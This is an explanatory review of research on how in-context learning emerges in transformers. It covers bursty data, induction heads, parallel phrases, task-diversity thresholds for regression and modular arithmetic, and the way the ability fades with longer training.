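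This shows that suitable data does not produce in-context learning in every architecture, but other experiments suggest that recurrent networks are capable of it. An LSTM outperformed a transformer in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, and some of the networks deliberately meta-trained in 2016 were recurrent. Riechers and colleagues trained a GRU, another recurrent network, on their toy corpus about Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka. It reached nearly the same loss as a transformer at every position, and its loss showed the same bump during training, even though a GRU lacks the attention needed to form an induction head.

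In those cases, though, the model could get the information only from the context, whereas with the Omniglot data it could always memorise instead. The 12-layer LSTM also had about a quarter fewer parameters than the transformer. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) tested thirteen architectures on a bursty image task, and *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* describes the overall evidence on architecture as mixed. It is safer to conclude only that these recurrent networks did not learn the in-context solution under these conditions.

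### A race between two solutions

In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning appeared even though a model could reach zero loss on every sequence by memorising the labels. A model that only looked up labels in the context would fail on nearly all the non-bursty sequences. The argument that a low loss requires inference from context therefore does not explain these results.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, explains this by how quickly a network finds each solution. Reddy used a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier, and replaced the images with random vectors. Each class had a central vector, and its members were noisy copies of it. With eight items in the context and 32 possible labels, this network reproduced the effects of burstiness, number of classes, variation within a class and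 Zipfian frequencies.

On Reddy's account, both solutions develop independently during training, at different rates. More classes and more variation slow down memorising, while more copies of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning. Whichever solution develops first brings the loss close to zero, leaving little gradient to develop the other. Under a Zipfian distribution with exponent 1, the network memorises common classes early. The rare classes keep the loss up until an in-context mechanism forms, and then there is little gradient left to memorise them. This would explain why the Omniglot models never memorised rare characters.

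The trade-off does not come from a lack of capacity in the network. In another experiment, the same small network learned to use both context and memory when some training sequences had new classes with random labels, which made the context necessary, and others could be solved only from memory.

The race explains the direction of each effect better than the exact amounts. Reddy's network always ended up memorising if even a small share of sequences was not bursty, whereas the Omniglot models learned from context even when 10% of sequences were not bursty.

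### Why the ability appears abruptly

In Reddy's network, in-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to answer with a random label from the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. When accuracy jumped, the two attention layers took on the pattern of an induction head.

Reddy reduces this process to three numbers that start near zero. Call a the strength with which labels attend to the preceding item, b the strength with which the query attends to a matching label, and c the strength with which the classifier turns a retrieved label into an answer. With N labels in the context and L labels in total, the loss is

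log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where z = c(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N), z′ = c·eʸ/(eʸ + 2N) and y = b·eᵃ/(eᵃ + N)

z measures how much higher the network scores the right label than the other labels in the context, and z′ how much higher it scores the right label than those outside the context. At the start both are zero and the loss is log L, the loss from guessing among all 32 labels. Only c has a gradient, because changing b has no effect while c is zero, and changing a has no effect while b is zero. As c slowly grows, z′ grows but z stays at zero, and the loss moves towards log N, the loss from guessing among the eight labels in the context. Once c is nonzero, b has a gradient, and once b is nonzero, a has one too. The loss then falls steeply because y appears in an exponent.

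The formula predicts that if every context contains all the possible labels, so that L equals N, the network has nothing to learn in the slow phase. Even c then has no gradient at the start. Reddy trained a stripped-down model, with only a few attention parameters and a classifier, on such data. Two of six runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled into a worse one. The full network did not learn the solution reliably on this data either. A version of the stripped-down model with just two attention parameters, those of an induction head, also reproduced the effects of burstiness, class number, variation and skew. These results are good evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning in this network, though Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms.

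### Parallel phrases in ordinary text

Text on the web isn't arranged as items followed by labels. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for something in real text that could play a similar role. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context window that follow the same template. For example, an article on infant mortality contained "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013". The pair works like two examples of a small task in which the model completes a phrase about mortality with a year.

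To find such pairs automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one gradient step on an earlier phrase. If this made the last word of a later phrase more probable, they counted the two phrases as parallel. The detected pairs included repeated phrases, similar grammatical constructions, formatting patterns and facts of the same kind, such as basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average.

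The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. They tested these models on nine tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a string, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. In-context accuracy, measured as the margin above chance, fell by 51% on average. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places reduced it by about 2%. Accuracy fell proportionally more in the smallest model (from 17.3 to 5.1 points above chance) than in the largest (from 38.7 to 24.0).

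Models trained on text without parallel structures could still do the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, they were about as accurate as models trained on randomly altered text. Removing the parallel structures had mainly weakened their ability to work out the task from the prompt.

Exact repetition, which is one kind of parallel structure, does not seem to explain the whole effect. When Chen and colleagues left exact repetitions intact and disrupted only other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38%. Even accuracy on copying fell, by 82%. Disrupting words that depended on distant text in other ways reduced accuracy by only 17.5%. Because the method for finding parallel structures selects, almost by definition, places where learning from earlier text helps, the larger drops could have reflected dependence on earlier text in general. The smaller drop suggests that similarity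 between phrases contributes something beyond that.

The evidence is weaker on where the ability originally comes from, because all the models had finished their normal training and could already learn from context. The altered text put a random word where the context would have been most useful, which trained the models to stop relying on the context. Chen and colleagues chose this method because skipping those words would have left the existing ability in place, and training new models from scratch was too expensive.

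### Training without a reward for repetition

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find out whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on the copying that induction heads perform. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but excludes some tokens from the loss. When a pair "A B" repeats in the context, the model's prediction of the repeated B does not count. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The method not only removes the reward for copying but also penalizes it, because wherever A recurs and the prediction does count, the next token has not followed A earlier in the context, so copying is always wrong.

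The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on about 42 billion tokens of text each, one normally and one with HAPAX. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated string of random tokens. The number of excluded tokens did not cause this gap. After 5,000 steps, a control model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded scored 93.5% on this test, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

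Şahin and colleagues gave the models extractive and abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt, to see what else had changed. In extractive tasks the answer is in the input, while in abstractive tasks the model has to produce it, such as "Cairo" for "Egypt" after examples of other countries and their capitals. Some of the accuracies are shown below.

| Task | Type | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
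|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | Extractive | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find a person's name | Extractive | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Turn present tense into past | Abstractive | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Name a country's capital | Abstractive | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Translate a Spanish word | Abstractive | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Classify sentiment | Abstractive | 64.6% | 17.4% |

HAPAX reduced accuracy on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Over 34 abstractive tasks, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 20.6% with ordinary training to 19.5% with HAPAX. Accuracy improved on linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, but got much worse on sentiment, news classification and multiple-choice questions.

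The tasks that got worse have few possible answers, so the right answer often appears as a label in one of the examples. A model can therefore do well on them by copying, even though they are classed as abstractive. When the researchers removed examples that shared the right answer, the ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment dropped to 2.7%, and its average over all 34 tasks dropped to 15.1%. The HAPAX model's average rose to 22.1%. Part of that advantage may come from a tendency to avoid repeating labels, since a copied label is always wrong in this version of the test. Of the ten attention heads in the HAPAX model that best matched repeated text, six made the repeated token less likely.

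In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 attention heads suddenly came to match repeated text strongly. Only one did in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Function-vector heads, which encode a whole task, still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for the abstractive tasks. The abstractive ability appeared at about the same point in training in both models.

This weakens the idea that in-context learning in general requires the sudden formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had linked the two partly because models abruptly get better at using earlier text. When Şahin and colleagues measured this improvement only on tokens that copying could not predict, the abrupt change disappeared and the two models did about equally well.

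The results also limit how far the Omniglot experiments and Reddy's model apply to language models. In both, the right answer is always a label in the context, so they concern the kind of in-context learning that HAPAX damaged. The abstractive kind must depend on something else in the training text, plausibly parallel phrases that are not exact repetitions, but HAPAX did not test this.

These findings are provisional. Accuracy was low on many tasks in both models, and the main results come from one training run per method, although two further runs and a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also excluded repetitions of similar tokens, removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut average abstractive accuracy to 10.9%. The researchers point out that excluding so many tokens may also have removed useful training unrelated to copying.

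### When word association is enough

Some abstractive tasks may require very little learning from the prompt. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, analysed a simple, older kind of language model that has no attention and predicts a word from the unordered set of words around it. They proved that this model can complete a list of countries and capitals if each country often occurs near its capital in the training data.

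In the simplest case, every training sentence contains one country and its capital. The model then gives the right answer only if the list of examples in the prompt is short enough. The examples do not help, because the last country's name already indicates its capital. Examples become useful when the training data associates a country with both its capital and its currency. If training sentences contain two capitals or two currencies together, earlier capitals in the list make the model more likely to answer with another capital.

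Wibisono and Wang also found signs of association in a large model, LLaMA 2. The model named a country's capital correctly 96% of the time when the capital was the country's largest city, but only 58% of the time when it was not. They do not conclude that transformers learn from context by association. In the HAPAX experiments, five examples gave higher accuracy than one on most tasks, so those models did use their prompts. Still, naming a capital correctly is weaker evidence of in-context learning than answering correctly with an invented label.

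A model cannot use word association to apply a rule such as "give the first letter of this word" to words that never occurred in training. For such tasks, Wibisono and Wang proved that a model needs information about word order, and training text that groups irrelevant words in blocks so that they don't interrupt the pattern. They also report that if related word pairs occur only at fixed positions in training sentences, a model of any architecture fails to learn to complete them at other positions in a prompt.

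### In-context learning from genomes

If features of natural text produce in-context learning, those features might be unique to human language. Most demonstrations outside language do not settle this, because they used models, such as the image-and-text model Flamingo, that developers had trained on sequences of examples. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* instead tests Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide in DNA sequences. The largest has 40 billion parameters, and its training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

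The researchers wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits. The rules were unrelated to biology and included flipping every bit, reversing the string and shifting it one place to the right. Two nucleotides, chosen at random for each prompt, stood for 0 and 1, and another separated the examples. For comparison, the researchers gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of language models, with random digits in place of nucleotides.

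The largest Evo2 model was right 15.0% of the time with one example and 41.1% of the time with 128. The largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion parameters, went from 14.0% to 33.8%. In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Some of the success with few examples was probably luck, because about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones. But always giving the most common output in the prompt did not become more accurate with more examples, so the models must have learned something about how inputs relate to outputs.

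A more biological test gave a similar result. Evo2 had to decide whether a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region where the reading of a gene begins, using arbitrary labels that changed with each trial. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, about what guessing would give.

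Long runs of a few symbols are common in DNA but rare in text, so Evo2's higher scores on the bit strings don't show that it is the better learner. For example, Qwen3 copied its input in only one of eight trials with the unfamiliar coding, but it does so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

Human language is therefore not necessary for in-context learning to appear. The researchers see this as support for the view that large-scale prediction of any richly patterned data can produce it. Their results are also consistent with an explanation based on the statistics of the data, because DNA, like language, has repeated sequences, recurring motifs and long-range dependencies. Chan and colleagues never claimed that burstiness and rare items were unique to language, and they trained their own models on images. The Evo2 study tested models that were already trained and did not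 vary their training data, so it cannot identify which features of the genome were responsible.

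## How many different tasks must a model see before it can learn new ones?

In linear regression, each task is a single vector, so researchers can easily change the number of tasks without changing much else about the data, which is hard to do with text. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on up to about a million such tasks and tested them on tasks they had not seen in training.

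### A fixed stock of tasks

In the main experiment, a task is a vector w of eight numbers. Before training, the researchers drew M vectors from a normal distribution with variance 1 and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M vectors at random and generated 16 new inputs x, each with the label y = w · x plus noise of variance 0.25. The transformer had to predict each label from the pairs before it, so it had between 0 and 15 examples to use.

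The main model had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. That is two million sequences per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with 32,768. The inputs and noise were always new, so only the vectors repeated.

The researchers then tested each model on fresh sequences generated from its M training vectors and on sequences generated from new vectors drawn from the same normal distribution.

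### Two predictors for comparison

The best possible predictor is the specialised one (dMMSE) on the training tasks and the general one, ridge regression, on new tasks. The earlier regression formulas apply with a noise variance of 0.25 and a task variance of 1, so the specialised predictor weights each stored vector wᵢ in proportion to exp(−2‖y − Xwᵢ‖²), where ‖y − Xwᵢ‖² is the vector's total squared error on the examples, and ridge regression adds 0.25 I to XᵀX. Before the first example, ridge regression estimates zero and the specialised predictor estimates the average of its stored vectors.

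A one-dimensional case shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose training contained only w = 1 and w = −1, and the new task is w = 0.4. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.4, the stored value 1 has about 25 times the weight of −1, so the specialised estimate is 0.92. Ridge regression gives 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. After 16 such examples, the specialised estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is 0.39.

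The two formulas are related. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that replacing the stored vectors with a bell curve of the same mean and covariance turns the specialised predictor into a ridge formula that uses this mean and covariance. The general predictor therefore needs only the mean and covariance of the training tasks. In eight dimensions these amount to 44 numbers, whereas a list of 32,768 vectors contains 262,144.

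### Where the threshold lies

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the specialised predictor's. The transformer was nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved away from the specialised predictor's and towards ridge regression's. On new tasks, it then did much better than the specialised predictor. That predictor also improves as its stock of vectors grows, but far more slowly than the transformer.

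This change was gradual, so the error curve alone does not identify a threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by giving the models more data per task, doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences in each training step while keeping the same M vectors. One would expect this extra practice on the same tasks to push a model towards the specialised predictor at every value of M.

Up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more data made the models more specialised. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it had the opposite effect, moving their predictions closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold lies between these two numbers, and doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size put it in the same range. The researchers infer that with unlimited data per task, the gradual change would become sudden.

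Training on fewer tasks than the threshold can still help a model with new ones. A model trained on 2¹⁰ (1,024) tasks beat the specialised predictor on new tasks, though it fell short of ridge regression. But below the threshold, enlarging the dataset without adding tasks makes a model worse at learning new ones.

Goddard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in regression without noise, where the specialised predictor picks the stored vector that fits best. Their transformers performed about as well as this predictor when trained on few tasks and better when trained on many.

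### Could it be blurred memory or too little training?

A transformer might do well on new tasks because it cannot store tens of thousands of vectors accurately. If each stored vector also represented the vectors near it, it would fit more new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing every vector in the specialised predictor with a small bell curve centred on it, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. From 2¹³ (8,192) tasks upwards, the transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor. This rules out uniform blurring as the explanation, but not every kind of imprecise memory.

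They also tested whether the models above the threshold had just not trained long enough to specialise. They used a smaller, four-layer model, which has a lower threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 tasks. Training it on eight times as much data did not move the threshold.

With few tasks, the small model's predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away. The more tasks there were, the later this turn came. Its timing scaled roughly with the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled the time. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this relation no longer held, and the predictions were still approaching ridge regression when training ended after two million steps. This is good evidence that the lack of a turn wasn't simply due to undertraining. A turn after a much longer run remains possible, and the researchers note that they could only train for a finite time,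 with a learning rate that fell towards zero.

A further test used new tasks on a path between two training vectors. With 2⁵ (32) pretraining tasks, the transformer matched the specialised predictor all along the path and did badly in the middle. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) pretraining tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even in the middle, where the specialised predictor still did badly.

The researchers also took small models trained on M tasks and averaged each one's weights with those of a model that had received a new vector for every sequence. When M was about 2¹³ or more, the averaged network's training loss was nearly as low as that of the two originals, but with fewer tasks it was much higher. Averaging networks that have learned unrelated solutions usually raises the loss, so the models trained on many tasks had probably learned much the same solution as the model with unlimited tasks.

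### Why the better learner has a higher training loss

The specialised predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. With squared error, the cost of departing from it has a simple form:

loss of any predictor = loss of the specialised predictor + average squared difference between their predictions

The training loss is averaged over training sequences. A transformer that does better than the specialised predictor on new tasks must make different predictions from it. Because noise can make any set of labels occur under any training task, a different prediction always raises the average training loss.

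Above 2⁶ tasks, the transformers' predictions moved towards ridge regression even on the training tasks, and their training loss was measurably higher than the minimum. In principle, a network could avoid almost all of this extra loss by acting as the specialised predictor whenever the examples fit a stored vector and switching to ridge regression only when they fit none, which would rarely happen in training.

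This limits the argument that a model with a low loss must perform Bayesian inference over its training tasks. The argument holds for the models trained on few tasks. With many tasks, gradient descent settled on a predictor with a higher loss than the minimum, and the model could learn new tasks because it did not reach that minimum. Raventós and colleagues suggest that something in the training process implicitly favours the general solution. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind from how much data a model needs to learn the individual tasks.

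The word "non-Bayesian" in the title of the 2023 paper describes the models above the threshold only relative to the list of tasks they trained on, since ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor.

The models' prior still came from the data. When the researchers drew the training vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Beyond it, the models approached the performance of one trained on unlimited tasks from that distribution, which shows that they had generalised from a finite sample of tasks to the distribution behind it.

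### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in more dimensions, using a 12-layer model, two context examples per dimension and a constant signal-to-noise ratio. The threshold was about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, although the researchers located it only to the nearest power of two.

That growth is modest compared with the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks, which rises exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ (about a million) training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the specialised predictor got steadily further from it as the dimension increased.

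Stronger weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, lowered the threshold. But it also made the models above the threshold imitate ridge regression less accurately.

Larger models tended to need more tasks. The four-layer model's threshold was about an eighth of the main model's, and making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the main model had no clear effect. Larger models may need more tasks because they have more room to store individual ones, at least up to a point. Despite its lower threshold, the small model was less accurate on new tasks overall.

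### An exact result for one attention layer

These thresholds come from trial and error with particular networks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived one mathematically for a single layer of linear attention. Given ℓ examples in d dimensions, a simplified version of the layer predicts

ŷ = (1/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ Γ x

This resembles the single step of gradient descent that attention can carry out, except that training can adjust a whole d × d matrix Γ. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains that the layer has to learn to separate the task vector w from the covariance of the inputs, because the sum mixes them. If Γ is the inverse of that covariance, it cancels the covariance and leaves w · x.

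The theory describes the limit of very large dimension d. The context length must then grow in proportion to d, because a context needs about d examples to determine d unknowns. The number of training tasks k must also grow in proportion to d to estimate the covariance of all tasks from the training tasks. The number of training sequences n must grow in proportion to d², because Γ has d² entries to learn.

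Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by a gap g, the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has a gap of zero because it does not use the list of training tasks at all. As contexts grow long and training sequences plentiful, the layer's gap approaches

g = (1 − k/d)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k < d, and g = 0 if k > d

where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is the ratio n/(dℓ). The threshold is exactly k = d, one training task per dimension.

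Without noise, the gap below the threshold is 1 − k/d. For example, 60 training vectors in 100 dimensions span at most 60 independent directions, so on average 40% of a new vector's squared length lies outside the directions they span. The gap is then 0.4, on a scale where the labels have a variance of 1. It falls to zero once the training vectors span every direction.

When contexts are shorter, the gap persists at k = d and shrinks in proportion to d/k above that point. k would have to grow exponentially with d for the specialised predictor to reach a given error on new tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition at k = d remains when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and does not depend on the distribution of test tasks.

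One task per dimension is not a general rule. In eight dimensions, it would require only eight tasks, but the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on 64 tasks still behaved like the specialised predictor. A single linear layer has only the matrix Γ, so it can use the directions that its training tasks share but cannot pick out one stored vector from a long list. A deep transformer can pick out a stored vector, so it can do well in training without learning to handle new tasks.

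Lu and colleagues also trained a nonlinear transformer with two blocks, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Its gap depended on k/d in nearly the same way in all three cases and approached zero slightly before k = d. The much higher threshold in the earlier experiments may not conflict with this result, because the amount of data was very different. In 20 dimensions, the two-block model had 4,000 training sequences, shown repeatedly, or about 200 per task at k = d. The eight-layer model with 64 tasks had two million per task, which gave it far more opportunity to learn each vector. The two groups also define the threshold differently. Lu and colleagues use a gap in error, while the earlier group uses the effect of extra data.

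Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree closely with the formulas. The theory also assumes that the network trains on a fixed dataset until it fits the data, whereas language models usually train on text that is nearly all new to them.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for a similar layer of finite size, with a different task for every training sequence. Adding tasks raised the training error and lowered the error on new tasks, and a higher dimension required more tasks. The training error rises here because the layer has D(D + 1) adjustable weights in D dimensions and cannot fit many more sequences than that individually.

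### Arithmetic with remainders

In regression, similar vectors give similar answers, so a stored task that only roughly matches the new one still helps somewhat. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, studied tasks without this property. Each task is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the model has to compute z = ax + by modulo 29, the remainder after dividing by 29. For the task (3, 5), the inputs x = 10 and y = 4 give 30 + 20 = 50, so z = 21.

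There are 29 × 29 = 841 such tasks, and any two of them give the same answer on only one in 29 input pairs, so a model that recalls the wrong task will rarely answer correctly. Each context contained up to 32 solved examples but not the values of a or b. The researchers trained transformers with two, four and six layers on some of the tasks and held back the others for testing, along with some of the input pairs.

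The six-layer model could solve new tasks after training on at least 256 tasks, about 30% of all possible tasks. With fewer, it learned at most to apply its training tasks to new inputs. He and colleagues describe this as identifying which stored task the examples come from. This is still in-context learning, but of the specialised kind.

As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, similar to the regression result, where training loss was higher than necessary. At 256 tasks, the two-layer model did not learn to solve new tasks, the four-layer model did, and the six-layer model gained the ability but lost it as training continued. The reported threshold for six layers therefore depends on stopping training early, and it comes from the best of three runs.

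The researchers could partly identify the methods behind the new ability. With few examples, the models used one whose inputs could be scaled to match the current inputs. If (2, 3) gives 7, then (4, 6) must give 14, whatever a and b are. With about ten examples, the four-layer model could also combine several by adding them together. The results for (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, determine the result for every other pair. The two-layer model rarely did this and remained less accurate. Both methods work for every (a, b), so neither requires the task to have been in the training set.

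Learning depended on how the training batches were built as well as on the number of tasks. He et al. chose training tasks in groups of four that formed rectangles in the grid of possible (a, b) pairs. Each batch included every task equally often, with the same inputs for each task. When they sampled batches at random instead, the models failed to learn any of the tasks.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) tested six-layer transformers on the same kind of arithmetic, with 32 to 512 training tasks and four runs per setting. Models trained on 256 or 512 tasks reached high accuracy on new tasks when the inputs were familiar. When the inputs were new too, success also depended on the share of input pairs in the training data.

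### What counts as a different task?

The "new" tasks in these experiments all come from the same family as the training tasks. The regression models were trained only on linear functions and tested on other linear functions from the same distribution. The arithmetic models always computed ax + by modulo 29. Letey describes the test as one on new relationships "from the same family of functions". Raventós and colleagues call their new tasks "fundamentally new", which is true in that no stored vector solves them. But a threshold measured within one family is not evidence that a model could learn a different form of rule from its context.

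Even within a family, the number of tasks is an incomplete measure of diversity. A thousand nearly identical vectors are effectively close to one task, so the spread of the tasks is a second kind of diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that some papers define task diversity as the number of tasks from one class of functions and others as the number of different classes. It proposes another definition, based on the low-dimensional subspaces in which the tasks lie.

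When tasks come from more than one family, which ones a model has seen may matter more than how many. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1 to 16 distinct integer tasks, such as addition and reversing digits. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number before a given one. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this is not in-context learning, but the experiment shows what the variety of training tasks contributes to learning a new one.

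Models trained on four tasks were right 0.3% of the time, and those trained on eight were right 72% of the time. One of the eight tasks was finding the *next* number, and removing it lowered accuracy to 17%. Removing it also changed how much the models practiced the other tasks, so its relatedness to the test task may not explain the whole drop. Training on 16 tasks instead of eight lowered accuracy to 21%, or to 36% with twice as much training.

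Nobody has a settled way to count the tasks in ordinary text. Translating English into French and into German could be one task or two, and a list of countries and capitals could be its own task or one case of recalling facts. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. They suggest that a moderate threshold like the one in regression may explain why language models can do many things that look unlike their training text. For now, researchers cannot calculate whether a corpus is above such a threshold and can only test the models trained on it.

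## Why can in-context learning fade as training continues?

A model tested at the end of training might have performed differently earlier or later. The six-layer transformer of He and colleagues, for example, learned to solve new arithmetic tasks and then lost the ability as training continued. The Omniglot models of Chan and colleagues looked more stable. When every training sequence contained the query's character, in-context learning was still strong at the end of their runs, after about 500,000 steps.

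In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared.

### A hundred times more training

The set-up had favoured in-context learning in the earlier experiments. It used a 12-layer model and 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. All the training sequences were bursty, so the model could get every answer right by copying a label from the context. The test for in-context learning was also the same as in those experiments.

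Test accuracy peaked after the point where the earlier runs had stopped, then slowly declined. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the decline. The model already answered the training sequences correctly, but the loss could still fall because it also depends on the probability the model gives the right label. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss by a factor of ten.

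Chan and colleagues had already seen some fading in models trained partly on non-bursty sequences. That fading is easier to explain, because a model can solve those sequences only from memory, whereas nothing in the longer experiment's training data required memory.

The model was also very unlikely to see the same sequence twice, because there are about 10²⁷ possible sequences and the longest runs used 1.6 billion. But those 1.6 billion sequences contained only 32,000 drawings, so each drawing appeared roughly 450,000 times, often enough for the model to memorise its label.

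### What speeds up or delays the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data to see what affects the fading.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as steep |
| Wider vectors at each position | Higher | Gentler |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
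| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | Lower | Steeper |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 1 | Much later | Gentle |
| Zipfian frequencies, exponent 2 | None | None |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | Present | None during the run |

The number of characters mattered more than the number of drawings. Among datasets of 256,000 drawings, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. This may be because each character came up less often when there were more of them.

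With a Zipfian exponent of 1, the earlier models had both memorised common characters and learned from context. In the longer runs, models had both abilities only if training stopped at the right time. The researchers found no setting that clearly preserved both indefinitely.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from the language model LLaMA, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. In-context learning reached a lower peak and faded sooner than with the drawings, and with one random initialisation it never appeared. So fading isn't specific to images, but the model's task was still to label items, which is very different from predicting ordinary text.

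L2 regularisation favours small weights by adding a constant multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A moderate penalty preserved in-context learning until the end of the runs, while in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than the in-weights solution. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded, and the model did not memorise the labels either.

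### Evidence of competition

In-context and in-weights learning might compete for room in the vector that all the layers share at each position, which would explain why wider vectors slow the decline. But extra width might instead slow it by making models better at learning from context. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained some models on tasks they could solve only from context and others on tasks they could solve only from memory. Width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so they attribute the slower decline to reduced competition.

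The researchers also applied weight decay to only some parts of the model. Decaying the attention layers did not prevent the fading, but decaying either the perceptrons or the network that processes the images reduced it. Other research had located stored facts in the perceptrons, so making memorisation harder seems to protect in-context learning. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the in-context solution loses the competition because it is slightly less precise. Softmax attention always leaves some weight on the wrong items, and the context shows different drawings of the character from the one in the query. A model that learns the label in its weights could eventually assign it slightly more probability, and even a small increase lowers the loss.

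### A hybrid of context and memory

The model does not seem to have simply switched to memory, which should have let it label queries whose character was missing from the context. Its accuracy on those queries rose only very slowly, although it got the training sequences right. In a further experiment, the researchers placed the right label in the context beside the wrong character, and accuracy began to rise sooner. The labels in the context were apparently still helping, even when they were attached to other characters.

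Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out how this strategy operates in a much smaller network. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no perceptron layers. It trained on 12,800 characters, again with fixed labels, and each context contained only two labelled images, one of which showed the query's character.

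In-context learning again rose and faded. A hybrid replaced it, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. The right label has to appear somewhere in the context, but the network takes the pairing of character and label from its weights, much like someone on a multiple-choice test who picks a familiar answer from the options but couldn't have recalled it unaided.

Suppose that character A always had the label 24 in training and B always had 25. With another drawing of A as the query, different contexts separate the possible strategies:

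| Context | In-context learning | Hybrid | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 24, B is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A is 0, B is 1 | 0 | Guesses 0 or 1 | 24 |
| C is 24, D is 31 | Guesses 24 or 31 | 24 | 24 |
| C is 30, D is 31 | Guesses 30 or 31 | Guesses 30 or 31 | 24 |
| A is 25, B is 24 (flipped labels) | 25 | 24 | 24 |

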